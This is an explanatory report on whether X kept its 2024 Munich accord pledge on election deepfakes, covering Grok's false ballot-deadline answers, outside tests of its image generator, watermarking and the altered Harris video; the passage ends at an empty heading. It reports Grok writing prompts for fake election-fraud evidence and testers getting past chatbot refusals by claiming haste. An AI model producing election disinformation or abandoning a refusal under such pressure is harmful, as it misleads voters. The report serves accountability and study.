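# Did X keep its 2024 Munich pledge on election deepfakes?

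## What X promised, and whether it covers Grok's false ballot-deadline answers

The Munich accord is a voluntary pledge by technology companies to limit deceptive AI-generated content in the 2024 elections, when more than 40 countries were due to vote. Companies announced it on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual security policy meeting in Germany. The full text is the conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). Twenty companies signed at launch, including X, the social media platform formerly called Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022. Other original signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. The conference, which convened the companies, now lists 27 signatories.

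X's signature was a surprise. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that an earlier announcement of the pending accord had not mentioned the company, and that Musk had sharply cut its content-moderation teams. Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, said in a statement that "every citizen and company has a responsibility to safeguard free and fair elections."

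Five months later, X's built-in chatbot, Grok, was giving users false answers about ballot deadlines in the US presidential election. Whether this broke the pledge depends on the accord's wording, which is much narrower than its title.

### The definition and the eight commitments

Most of the accord depends on one defined term, Deceptive AI Election Content. The term covers realistic sound recordings, pictures and videos that someone has made with AI and that mislead in one of two ways. They either deceptively misrepresent how a candidate, election official or other key figure looks, sounds or behaves, or they misinform voters about the time, place or method of lawful voting. The term does not cover written text or "cheapfakes", manipulations made with older tools, although the signatories acknowledged that cheapfakes can do the same damage.

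Seven broad goals come first: prevention, provenance (attaching information about where a file came from), detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. The eight commitments follow. In plain words, each signatory agreed to:

1. develop and use technology that reduces the risk, such as watermarks or signed metadata, and work toward attaching machine-readable information to realistic AI-generated media, "as appropriate";
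2. assess its AI models for the risk that people will use them to make Deceptive AI Election Content;
3. seek to detect such content on its platforms, where the content is meant for the public and people could mistake it for real;
4. seek to "appropriately address" what it detects, while safeguarding satire, art, education and political expression;
5. share good practice with other companies, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals;
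6. tell the public how it deals with such content, for instance by publishing its policies;
7. keep talking to civil society groups, academics and other experts;
8. support efforts to make the public more aware of such content and harder to deceive.

Most of these commitments are hard to break. A company that seeks to detect deepfakes meets that commitment even if it misses nearly all of them. The third commitment gives examples of what a company "might" do, including providing a button for reporting suspected fakes. The fourth applies only to content the company has already detected, so a platform that looks less hard has less to address. "Working toward" sets no deadline for adding the information to files, and "as appropriate" lets each company decide which files need it. Even the prevention goal asks for "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" reasonable precautions, so, read literally,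 research alone would satisfy it.

O'Brien and Swenson pointed out at the time that the companies were not committing to ban or remove deepfakes, and suggested that the vagueness had probably helped win over such a varied group. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told them that nobody was trying to impose a "straitjacket". Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, gave the companies some credit but found the language weaker than one might have expected.

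The second and sixth commitments, to assess models and to tell the public something about the signatory's approach, are firmer than the rest because a signatory either did these things or did not. Outsiders can check the sixth most directly, since the accord does not require signatories to publish their assessments. Overall, the accord requires signatories to make an effort, so one bad output or one fake that slips through does not show a breach, though releasing a tool with no attempt at precautions comes much closer to one.

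The accord also provides for no auditor, reporting schedule or penalty, so the public had to rely on outside testers and on the companies' own accounts, such as X's letter to Senator Mark Warner. The commitments ran only "through 2024", so nothing that X or Grok did after 31 December 2024 can breach them.

### X signed, but xAI built Grok

X Corp., which runs the platform, signed the accord. xAI, Musk's AI company, developed Grok. It was legally separate from X Corp. in 2024 and is not on the list of signatories.

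X could therefore argue that it signed as a social network and is responsible only for what people post, but the accord's scope makes that difficult to defend. It covers Deceptive AI Election Content "created through" the signatories' publicly accessible, large-scale platforms, as well as content distributed on their social platforms. "Created through" refers to where a user makes the content, regardless of who trained the model. In the summer of 2024, X's paying subscribers used Grok as a feature of X, so it is hard to see how content they made with it would not count as created through X's platform.

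X could argue in two ways that the pledge did not make it responsible for Grok, but neither argument is strong. It could read "platforms" as meaning AI services, each the responsibility of its own developer, or say that a tool reserved for subscribers was not "publicly accessible". But anyone could subscribe, and the signatories' exemptions, for research demos and for products sold mainly to businesses, do not fit Grok. The fact that Grok belonged to another company is a stronger defence against the second commitment, on assessing models, because X may have had little power to test or change the model. Even so, X chose to offer it to its users. The wording on distribution clearly applies to X for anything posted there, whatever tool was used to make it.

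The officials who complained about Grok in August 2024 did not distinguish between X and xAI. Their letter, which the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) published, went to Musk at X Corp. and described Grok as X's AI search assistant. Musk has since merged X, xAI and his rocket company SpaceX, and by October 2026 Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, were seeking comment from "SpaceXAI". The merger does not change who signed the Munich pledge in 2024.

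### Nine states and a deadline that had not passed

President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, people were sharing an answer from Grok that said the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states: Alabama, Indiana, Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Ohio, Pennsylvania, Texas and Washington. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Al Schmidt is putting pressure on Elon Musk to do more* (2024) explained that this implied Vice President Kamala Harris could not appear on the ballot in those states.

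This was wrong for all nine states. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that the deadline had not passed in any state as of 30 July. Pennsylvania, for example, had until 27 August to send counties the candidates' names. The question was not obscure, either. In *Chatbots spread false information*, a briefing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, Tisler and Clapman (2024) explained that Biden had not yet become the nominee, so his party could formally nominate Harris. No legal or practical obstacle would keep her off the ballot.

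Only X's Premium and Premium+ subscribers could question Grok, which carried a disclaimer that they should verify its answers. These limits did little to contain the false deadline answer once people began copying it into posts on several platforms. The election officials said it reached millions of people but did not explain how they made that estimate. Grok kept repeating the false answer until a correction on 31 July, ten days after Biden withdrew.

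On 5 August, the secretaries of state of Minnesota, Michigan, New Mexico and Washington and Pennsylvania's secretary of the commonwealth wrote to Musk. Their counterparts in Alabama, Indiana, Ohio and Texas did not sign, Fortune (2024) reported. The five officials conceded that any chatbot can be expected to make errors, but they wanted a policy of sending users who asked about US elections to CanIVote.org, a nonpartisan site run by the National Association of Secretaries of State. They noted that OpenAI had already arranged this for ChatGPT. Steve Simon of Minnesota, who initiated the letter, called X "dismissive and detached", according to The Decoder's *X's Grok now sends users to vote.gov* (2024).

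Fernando (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s X changes Grok chatbot* that by 26 August X had changed Grok to open its answers to election questions with a line directing users to Vote.gov, a government site. The officials had asked for a different site, but they called both trustworthy and said they appreciated X's action and hoped for further improvements. X did not respond to Fernando's request for comment. The change did not affect Grok's ability to produce misleading election images.

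### Did the answers breach the accord?

The accord's wording does not cover Grok's false ballot-deadline answers. It defines Deceptive AI Election Content as audio, video and images, and Grok's answers were text. Counting screenshots of the answers would stretch the definition too far, even if many people saw them that way, because the AI generated only the text.

The subject of Grok's answer is a second, less decisive difficulty. The definition concerns false information about when, where and how people can vote, but the officials understood the answer to be about whether parties could still change the names on the ballot. Still, the answer referred only to "the ballot deadline", and a voter who saw it without the context might well have concluded that it was too late to vote. If Grok had put the same words into a generated image or a cloned voice, people could reasonably disagree about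 whether they fell within the definition.

The accord also emphasizes intent. Its opening describes the danger as the "intentional and undisclosed" generation and distribution of deceptive content, and its prevention goal concerns content that is "deliberately" deceptive. The five officials did not accuse anyone of meaning to mislead, nor did they invoke the accord. They appealed to X's responsibility to voters and to a 2022 post in which Musk said the platform needed to become by far the most accurate source of information about the world.

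The case against X has to start from the accord's wider aims. The signatories affirmed that protecting electoral integrity was a shared responsibility and called it essential to keep investing against other election risks too. They made "swift and proportionate responses" a goal. The eighth commitment mentions interfaces that give users useful context, which fairly describes the Vote.gov link. X did badly by those aims. Grok repeated a false statement about a presidential ballot for ten days, which is a long time in the middle of a change of candidate. X added the link to Vote.gov about five weeks after the first false answers, and only after the officials' letter, although OpenAI, a fellow signatory, had already shown how to do it.

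But almost all of those promises depend on the same defined term, Deceptive AI Election Content. The swift responses X promised are to incidents involving such content, and the eighth commitment is about public resilience to it. The passage on other election risks is in the preamble, gives cyber security as its example, and has no matching commitment. So Grok's false answers fell short of what Yaccarino said in February but did not break the commitments X signed.

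Oddly, the accord would cover a little-seen fake image with the wrong polling date, but it did not cover a false written answer that reached millions. This may be because cloned voices and faked pictures were the obvious threat when the accord was announced, and chatbots that got election rules wrong were not yet a prominent one. A month earlier, someone had used robocalls imitating Biden's voice to try to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary, and faked audio of a candidate had circulated before Slovakia's election the previous autumn.

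### How Grok's election answers have tested since

Even with the Vote.gov line, Grok declared winners too early. On election night in November 2024, the news site TechCrunch asked it who had won key states, and Grok named Donald Trump the winner in Ohio and North Carolina while votes were still being counted, according to Inside Telecom's *Musk’s Grok Chatbot Spreads US Election Results Misinformation* (2024). Trump did go on to carry both states. Like the ballot-deadline answers, these were text, so the accord did not cover them.

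Tests from 2026, long after the commitments had lapsed, had mixed results. The worst came from Forum AI, a startup that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions on news topics. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections contained a factual error, against nearly 36% for the four chatbots together. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts, so the result depends heavily on that model's accuracy.

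Grok's results were more ordinary on practical questions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models in June 2026 on 15 voter questions for each of ten US states, in English and Spanish. It rated 66% of Grok 4.3's English answers accurate and complete, compared with 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 84% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Meta scored slightly below Grok. Grok scored about 10 points lower in Spanish than in English. The remaining third of its English answers can't be compared with Forum AI's error rate, because it includes answers that were correct but left out something a voter would need, such as a deadline.

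The study has other limits, which do not all bias its results in the same direction. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where models are most likely to make mistakes, and asked each question only once. They also queried Grok through a developer interface, which may lack safeguards that users of the consumer product would see, such as the Vote.gov notice.

Grok handled loaded questions better than its 2024 record might have suggested. De la Fuente and colleagues also tested five prompts per state that contained false or misleading claims, such as those about noncitizen voting or hacked machines. Grok got a perfect score for refuting them, and it was the only one of the six models to reject a claim about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina. It also directed users to a reliable source more than 90% of the time. The Brennan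 Center found something similar that August. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that every chatbot the team tested disputed every election conspiracy theory, even under repeated questioning, although one in three responses contained a factual error.

That is hard to reconcile with the account of Raelyn Roberson, an election-protection organiser interviewed in Pressing Issues' *How Grok's Demons Are Already Haunting the 2026 Election* (2026). Roberson said that Grok repeats election conspiracy theories with confidence, and that on Election Day in 2025 it gave someone a guide to committing voter fraud. The interview includes examples but no error rates. Both accounts could be right, because Roberson was describing Grok's public replies to users on X, which may differ from its answers to a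 single question sent through a developer interface.

Grok's least flattering result in the Brennan Center's tests came when Norden's team asked chatbots to write a hundred prompts that a user could feed to other AI tools to produce fake evidence of election fraud. Most of the chatbots refused. Grok wrote the prompts, and its response included a warning that some of the material could lead to civil unrest and a statement that election disinformation was not among its disallowed activities. In a later run, it left out that statement but still wrote the prompts. This is the 2026 finding closest to the accord's subject, because the prompts were meant for images and other media and the deception was deliberate. In 2024 it would have been relevant to the prevention goal and to whether anyone had assessed the model.

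Chatbots have also begun to recommend candidates, which the accord never addressed. In Brazil, the campaign group Ekō found that Grok, ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had all done so and had given false or misleading information ahead of the 2026 elections, according to a summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Election Misinformation and Recommend Candidates in Brazil* (2026). McQue (2026) reported similar behaviour in the United States in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by the broadcaster NPR on 2 November, the day before the midterms.

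NPR's testers posed as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Grok first told them it "can't and won't" say whom to vote for, then answered a follow-up with a quick list of candidates. Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all gave lists to the liberal and the conservative but not to the independent, while Gemini refused all three. The test was small, and the testers overcame most refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published policies for the midterms, but SpaceX, by then the company behind Grok, had not, and it did not answer NPR's questions.

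## Grok's images of candidates: safeguards, outside tests and missing origin marks

On 13 August 2024, about two weeks after Grok stopped giving out a false ballot deadline, X's paying subscribers could start making images with it. They typed a description and could publish the result straight to X. The images came from Flux.1, a model made by Black Forest Labs. Unlike Grok's written answers, realistic fakes of candidates fall clearly within the Munich accord. Two of its commitments apply to the generator itself: the first, on limiting and marking AI media, and the second, on assessing models.

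In *X's new AI image generator will make anything* (The Verge, 14 August), Robertson reported that subscribers had posted pictures of Barack Obama taking cocaine and of Trump and Harris pointing guns. The Verge's own prompts produced a recognisable Trump in a dark uniform with misshapen Iron Cross insignia, and Grok refused only one request, for a naked woman. Asked about its limits, Grok listed several, including a rule against deepfakes intended to mislead. Robertson thought these were probably not real rules, because asking again produced different ones. xAI had not answered The Verge's question about whether any guardrails existed.

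### What the outside tests measured

NPR tried Grok's image generator in its first week and got images that looked like security-camera footage of people stuffing ballots into drop boxes, a scene from one of the most widespread false stories about the 2020 election. ChatGPT Plus refused the same prompt. Grok's images had garbled text and unnatural lighting, and Harris's face came out badly, though Eddie Perez, a former information integrity director at Twitter, pointed out that anyone could fix such flaws with graphics software. NPR did not report how many prompts it tried, so its test doesn't show how often Grok would produce such images.

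*Grok AI's New Image Generator Is a Willing Misinformation Superspreader* (Brewster and Rubinson, 2024) reports a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard gave Grok, Midjourney and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 the same 20 prompts, all based on false stories in its database. Grok produced a usable fake for 16, Midjourney for nine and DALL-E 3 for two. The article describes Grok as "at least 35 percent more likely" to produce one, but 35 is the gap in percentage points between Grok's 80% and Midjourney's 45%. Grok produced fakes about 1.8 times as often as Midjourney and eight times as often as DALL-E 3.

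Most of the prompts, such as those for Ukrainian athletes in ankle monitors and a worker dyeing the Seine blue, had nothing to do with elections. Only five concerned Trump or Harris as candidates, Biden's health or a polling place in Venezuela, and a couple more touched on the US campaign indirectly. Grok made images for all five, Midjourney only for the polling place, and DALL-E 3 for none. Five prompts are too few for a reliable rate, but the result fits OpenAI's and Midjourney's stated rules. OpenAI had set DALL-E 3 to reject requests naming public figures, and Midjourney had announced in March that it would block images of Biden and Trump.

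Grok's four refusals were inconsistent. It refused to produce an image of China's president, Xi Jinping, having a stroke, citing a rule against images about anyone's medical condition, but it produced one of a sick Biden in hospice care.

The test closest to the accord's subject came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that campaigns against hate speech and disinformation. For *Grok AI* (2024), CCDH researchers wrote 60 prompts about the US election. Grok refused none of them, according to The Independent's *X’s AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*. The images the researchers found convincing included Trump sick in bed and a brawl in a polling place with a booth on fire.

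Business Insider's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok generates fake US election images* (2024) and The Independent both reported that Grok accepted all 60 prompts, but neither said how many of the election images were convincing. The figure therefore measures only how often Grok accepted a prompt, and some of the images may not have fooled anyone. CCDH found that Grok easily made realistic images of Trump but had difficulty with Harris and with the vice-presidential candidates, Tim Walz and JD Vance.

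The same study tested 20 prompts for hateful images, and Grok refused 14 as first written. Grok evidently had a filter for hateful material, but it stopped none of the 60 election prompts. This makes it hard to argue that a technical limitation kept Grok from refusing them.

Grok's result is not directly comparable with an earlier CCDH figure of 41%, because the two measure different things. In March, CCDH (2024) published tests of Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio, using 40 election prompts on each. The 41% is the share of those 160 test runs that ended in a realistic and misleading image, including runs in which the researchers had reworded the prompt. At least two of three researchers had to agree that an image looked real and could mislead. DreamStudio rarely refused anything but scored only 35%, because many of its pictures contained obvious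 errors. Grok would also have scored below 100% on that measure, probably well below for images of Harris. Refusals are a more useful comparison. CCDH reported that ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked all the candidate images, and Grok blocked none.

Only some of the images in these tests would count as Deceptive AI Election Content. A fake photo of Trump in a hospital bed would count if someone passed it off as real. A fake photo of an anonymous man stuffing a ballot box is harder to classify, though it may be more dangerous, because the definition does not clearly cover invented evidence of fraud by strangers.

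Some other image generators were permissive too. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) turned news headlines about eight politicians into 400 prompts and sent them every week from August to November to OpenAI, Stability AI and a smaller service, StarryAI. They did not test Grok. StarryAI blocked nothing. Stability AI, which had also signed the accord, blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, when its blocking rate rose to roughly 64%. OpenAI blocked about 17% and rewrote prompts before making the image, so that only 1% of the rewritten versions still named a politician.

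Greene and colleagues also criticised tests like CCDH's for using a few prompts on narrow topics at a single point in time, and for using prompts that may not resemble what users type. Their Stability AI findings show why the date matters, since a test in mid-October would have had a very different result from one a week or two later. Similarly, the August tests of Grok are weak evidence of what it would produce on the eve of the election.

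### Restrictions within days, and a second generator

Grok's limits changed quickly. On the Wednesday after launch, users posted nude images that NPR could not reproduce on Thursday. By Friday, Grok was refusing to show people holding guns, although NPR still found ways around that. Zach Praiss of the advocacy group Accountable Tech received an image of Harris with a firearm, along with a notice directing users to a government website for election information. NPR entered the same prompt and saw no notice. Digital Camera World's *X’s ethically lax generative AI Grok is now a free-for-all* later found that Grok was refusing violent images of recognisable people.

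Grok had these precautions, but they were mostly aimed at violence and nudity, and a picture of a candidate can be deceptive without containing either.

It is harder to establish whether anyone assessed the model before launch. Perez told NPR that the technology "appears this untested", and the timing of the restrictions supports that suspicion, since an ordinary misuse test would have turned up what reporters found in two days. This is an inference, though, and someone may have run such a test, kept the results private and released the generator anyway. X could also argue that Flux.1, like Grok itself, was another company's model. A breach of the second commitment is therefore plausible but not proven.

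X added a second image generator, xAI's own model Aurora, on 7 December, as Grok opened to people without a subscription. The Verge's *X gives Grok a new photorealistic AI image generator* described Aurora's images as far more photorealistic than the first generator's, with similarly few apparent restrictions. Aurora would depict public figures, including "a bloodied Donald Trump". Free users got only a few requests before reaching the paywall.

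When X released Aurora, the US election was over, but the accord still had more than three weeks to run, and Croatia held the first round of its presidential election on 29 December. The August tests do not cover Aurora, so the evidence on it is limited to what reporters tried in its first hours. Still, after nearly four months of published criticism, X gave a more realistic generator to more people without obviously tightening the rules on candidates.

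### "The most fun AI in the world"

X did not reply to NPR about the tests, and its press office sent Brewster and Rubinson only an automated message: "Busy now, please check back later." The Guardian's *Grok doesn’t reject prompts depicting violent and explicit content* reported that Musk called Grok "the most fun AI in the world!" He also said the generator let people "have some fun", reposted users' images and advertised the $8 monthly subscription.

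X has a serious defence because much of what people made with Grok was plainly a joke. Gizmodo's *Taylor Swift Pulling a 9/11 Gives Companies a Whole New Reason* described a flood of silly, provocative pictures, and Business Insider mentioned Trump and Harris shown kissing. The accord allows for satire, so X could permit nearly all of these images without breaking its pledge. A ban on all pictures of politicians, like OpenAI's, would stop a great deal of harmless political humour.

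The defence is much weaker for a plausible photograph of a candidate in a hospital bed. It also does not explain the lack of marks, because a small label identifying a picture of Trump and Harris kissing as AI-made would not spoil the joke. The image-forensics specialist Hany Farid told NPR (2024) later that month that even ordinary uses of AI can do harm, because they make people less willing to trust what they see. Trump had already exploited that distrust by falsely claiming that a real photograph of a Harris crowd was AI-generated.

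In late August, some Democrats in the House of Representatives urged the Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, to regulate election deepfakes made with Grok, according to OECD's *House Democrats urge FEC to regulate X's Grok-2 over election deepfakes* (2024). The commission's leadership cited First Amendment protections. In September the commission declined to write new rules on AI in campaign advertising, saying that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used. The First Amendment restrains the government, so it would not have stopped X from limiting or labelling what Grok produced for X's subscribers.

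### How marks on an AI image work

The simplest mark is a visible one: the software draws a logo or a few words onto the picture, and anyone can read it.

A hidden watermark is a pattern too faint to notice. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes two ways of adding one. The software can slightly alter the finished image, for instance by changing certain pixels. In a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually refining random noise, the developer can instead build the pattern into the initial noise. Only people with a detector designed to look for the pattern can learn anything from either kind of watermark.

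Metadata is information stored in the file next to the picture itself. A generator can write its name there, but anyone with the right software can change or delete the entry. C2PA, an open standard, makes tampering detectable in three steps:

1. The generator writes a record of which tool made the image and how, and ties it to the image with a short code calculated from the file's contents.
2. It signs the record with a private cryptographic key.
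3. Software that opens the file checks the signature and recalculates the code. If someone has altered the image or the record without signing a new one, the check fails.

Google Cloud's *Content Credentials* calls such a record "tamper-evident", which means that changes to it can be detected, but someone can still remove it. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, without the metadata. Many social platforms also strip metadata on upload to save bandwidth and protect privacy.

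| Mark | After a screenshot | After upload to a social platform | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Stays | Stays | Easy to crop or paint out |
| Hidden watermark | Usually stays | Usually stays, though compression can weaken it | Needs the right detector |
| Plain metadata | Lost | Often lost | Anyone can edit it |
| C2PA metadata | Lost | Lost unless the platform keeps it | A missing record proves nothing |

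Developers can combine these methods. Collomosse (2024) explains that if a platform strips the signed record from an image, software can use a watermark, or a fingerprint calculated from the image's appearance, to find a stored copy of the record. OpenAI says in *C2PA in ChatGPT images* that it now puts both C2PA metadata and a hidden watermark called SynthID in its images.

### What Grok's files carried in 2024

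Robertson reported at launch that OpenAI added an identifying watermark to its images and Grok did not. This is good evidence that Grok's images had no visible mark in August 2024. It is weaker evidence that the files had no hidden watermark or identifying metadata, because the article does not describe checking for either.

In early 2025, just after the accord lapsed, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined images from 50 generators, using one neutral prompt and one that asked for a deepfake of Trump. They recorded xAI as using plain metadata and a visible label, but not C2PA. This entry should be read with some caution because it names the model as Grok-1.5V, which interprets images but does not make them. However, a 2025 presentation hosted by the FPPC, California's political ethics regulator, also used an image credited to xAI's Grok on its slide about visible watermarks.

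Grok's images seem to have gained a visible mark between August 2024 and early 2025. The mark may have arrived with Aurora in December, within the accord's term, or a few weeks later, after the term had ended. The images may have carried plain metadata throughout, but they almost certainly lacked C2PA data, since the later tests did not find it either.

Marking the images would not have been difficult. Some of Black Forest Labs' models used an open-source library that could add and detect a hidden watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that a developer could switch the watermark off by disabling a single line of code, and they could not find a watermark in many of the services built on these models. To add C2PA records, X or xAI would have needed a signing certificate and an extra step before Grok delivered each file. X would then have had to keep or read the record when the image was uploaded.

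X had an even easier option for images that users posted directly from Grok. Because users made and published these images on the same service, X could have labelled the posts without relying on anything in the files. The labels would not have followed the images to other sites, but they would have shown users on X that the images were AI-generated.

The missing origin marks are the weakest part of X's record on the first commitment. Twelve weeks before the election, X released a generator that made realistic pictures of a presidential candidate with no visible mark, although fairly cheap ways of marking them existed. The accord's "as appropriate" left X some room, and X or xAI may have been working toward marks out of public view, but this seems a clear case where marking was appropriate.

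### Grok's marks in 2026

Grok still uses its own metadata system. PixelPeeper, which makes a metadata checker, says in *Detect AI-Generated Images* that Grok's files contain the user's prompt, encrypted, in custom metadata fields. The checker treats those fields as a sign of AI, but they are not a C2PA record. PixelPeeper also lists X among the platforms that remove metadata from images. X dropped C2PA after Musk took over, according to TechYes' *X is working on ‘Made with AI’ labels* (2026).

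Reports on X's labels conflict. Techweez's *X rolls out Made with AI label* (2026) reported in March that X was already tagging content made through Grok and was adding a label that users could apply to other AI material. The same month, Roboin's *Why is "Made with AI" automatically added to my X posts?* (2026) reported that X automatically labelled an uploaded image from ChatGPT but not those from Grok and Google's Gemini. Both accounts may be right if X tags images that users post directly from Grok but does not recognise them when they are saved and uploaded. Roboin's test was small, though, and X has not published how its labelling works.

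## How X handled deceptive election media: the altered Harris video and Community Notes

The third and fourth commitments cover how a platform detects and addresses deceptive content that people post, whichever tool made it. X's most awkward case came on 26 July 2024, when Musk posted the altered Harris video, 18 days before Grok could make images.

### The rule X already had

X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) bans media that "may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm". In a letter to Senator Mark Warner dated 7 June 2024, Fernández (2024), X's head of government affairs for the US and Canada, listed three criteria that its enforcement team considered:

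1. whether someone has significantly and deceptively altered, manipulated or fabricated the content;
2. whether the user shared it in a deceptive manner or with false context;
3. whether it is likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm.

The policy joins its three criteria with an "or" and then an "and", so the natural reading is that a post must meet the third and at least one of the first two.

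Under its policy, X can delete the content, label it, or lock or suspend the account. It reserves deletion for media likely to cause serious harm, such as by inciting violence or suppressing votes. In milder cases, X may add a label or warning, show the post to fewer people, or turn off likes, replies and reposts. Memes and satire are generally exempt unless they cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media".

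X's policy says only that it "may" label misleading media, but Fernández wrote in the letter that X would put visible labels on any manipulated media, including deepfakes, that had been "debunked by a credible source".

Fernández was vaguer about detection, saying that X was "exploring product interventions" to help it detect AI-generated content and working on a way for users to label their own. The label did not arrive until 2026. State election officials would have a direct route for reporting posts. Ordinary users could also report posts, and X (2026) later told a US appeals court that it had received about 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024. That figure covers every kind of complaint, so it doesn't show how many fakes people reported or what X did about them. All this probably satisfies the loosely worded third commitment, but nearly four months after signing, X was not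 describing a working detector for AI media.

X has since merged the rule into its broader *Authenticity* policy (2025). According to X's *California Terms of Service Report*, the merger did not change the rule's wording.

### The altered Harris video

Harris released her first campaign ad on 25 July 2024. The next day Christopher Kohls, a conservative YouTuber known as Mr Reagan, posted an altered version, which he labelled as parody on YouTube and X, ABC10 reported. It kept many of the original pictures but replaced Harris's narration with an AI imitation of her voice. The fake Harris calls herself a "diversity hire" and says she is the candidate because Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate".

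Musk shared the video that same Friday with the caption "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji. Fortune (2024) explained that users could find the parody label by clicking through to Kohls's post, but Musk did not tell them to in his caption. By Monday his post had 130 million views, according to ABC News' *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*.

The video was certainly altered significantly. X's policy lists overdubbed audio and AI simulations of real people as examples of significant alteration, and two specialists confirmed that AI had generated much of the soundtrack. It is less clear whether the alteration was deceptive, because Kohls made the video as a joke and called it one.

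Musk has a better defence on the second criterion. He never said the ad was real, and the emoji suggests he was laughing at it. Under the policy, however, it also matters whether the context "could result in confusion", even without intent to deceive. Musk made confusion more likely by leaving out the word "parody".

People disagreed most about the third criterion, widespread confusion. Farid, the forensics specialist, thought most viewers would not believe the voice was Harris's. Rob Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen was certain that most would take the video for real. Two newsletters agreed with Farid. Platformer's *Welcome to the shitpost election* called the parody fairly self-evident, and Indicator doubted that the video had fooled anyone whom a warning label might have helped. The script supports their view, since no candidate would launch a campaign by insulting herself.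 But none of these people had surveyed viewers, and with so many views, even a small share matters. If 1% of them misled someone, that would be 1.3 million views.

X therefore had good grounds for leaving the video up, but much weaker grounds for leaving it unlabelled. ABC10 had clearly debunked the video, finding that it was not a real Harris ad. Fernández had made his promise about labels only seven weeks earlier. X could reply that he meant only media that broke its policy, or that a joke doesn't need debunking. Even so, the copy on YouTube carried a label marking it as altered or synthetic.

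Contributors to Community Notes, the system in which X's users write context for posts, proposed several notes on the Friday night. One said that AI had generated the video and that Harris had never spoken the words, The Independent reported. No note or label had appeared by Monday. Three months later, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024) listed an accurate note on a post of the video as still unpublished. The post had 135 million views, so it was almost certainly Musk's.

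Musk responded late on the Sunday by pinning Kohls's original post to his profile and making a pun about parody not being a crime. Visitors to his profile could then see the parody label, but his first post stayed unchanged. X's lawyers similarly argued in 2026 that some people would reasonably see the video as satire because of what "Harris" says in it. They gave its title as "Kamala Harris Ad PARODY", wording that Musk's caption had left out.

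The accord protects satire, which is a sound reason not to delete the video and makes it debatable whether the video "deceptively" faked Harris at all. But that protection is a weak reason to leave the video unlabeled, because the fourth commitment, in the Munich Security Conference's text, also suggests adding context to make clear when AI has generated or manipulated something. X also could not claim that it had failed to notice the video. The phrase "seeking to appropriately address" is loose enough for X to deny a breach, but its handling of the video fell well short of what the commitment describes.

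### How Community Notes decides what to show

X relied heavily on Community Notes to handle deceptive election media. Fernández wrote that the system reduced X's dependence on centralised, manual moderation. By June 2024, Community Notes had more than 500,000 contributors in 70 countries.

New Community Notes contributors start by rating other people's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They can write notes once their ratings have matched the final outcome often enough. At first, only contributors can see a new note. An algorithm begins to score it after five ratings, and X shows it to everyone only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

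Suppose that 100 people rate two notes, and that their past ratings split them into a group of 80 and an opposed group of 20. The numbers here are invented:

| Proposed note | Group A finds it helpful | Group B finds it helpful | All raters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 76 of 80 (95%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 78% | Stays hidden |
| Second note | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 70% | Appears on the post |

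The first note is more popular, but nearly all its support comes from one side. The real algorithm doesn't sort raters into fixed groups. It estimates each rater's leaning from past ratings, works out how much of a note's support those leanings explain, and scores the note on the remaining support. It also gives more weight to raters with a good record.

This makes it difficult for one political camp to take over the system, but it also means that a correct note stays hidden if one camp dislikes it. A note can also stay hidden for better reasons. For example, some raters may have thought that an obvious parody of Harris needed no correction. X's staff do not choose which notes appear, so the system could not guarantee the labels that Fernández had promised.

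The most useful part of Community Notes against fakes is the media note, which an experienced contributor can attach to an image instead of to a single post. X's software then looks for other posts containing the same image and shows the note on those too. People rate the note on the post where they see it, which helps X find posts where it doesn't fit.

Fernández reported that about 3,500 media notes were showing on more than 331,000 posts and had 1.1 billion views, so each volunteer-written note appeared on roughly 95 posts on average. These are X's own figures, and they cover more than AI fakes, including notes on Photoshopped pictures, old war footage and clips from video games. The feature also supported only posts with a single image. Although the letter mentions video in places, it describes support for videos, GIFs and multiple images as unfinished. Unless X finished that work within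 seven weeks, a published note on the Harris video would not have spread to other copies.

### What notes achieved in 2024

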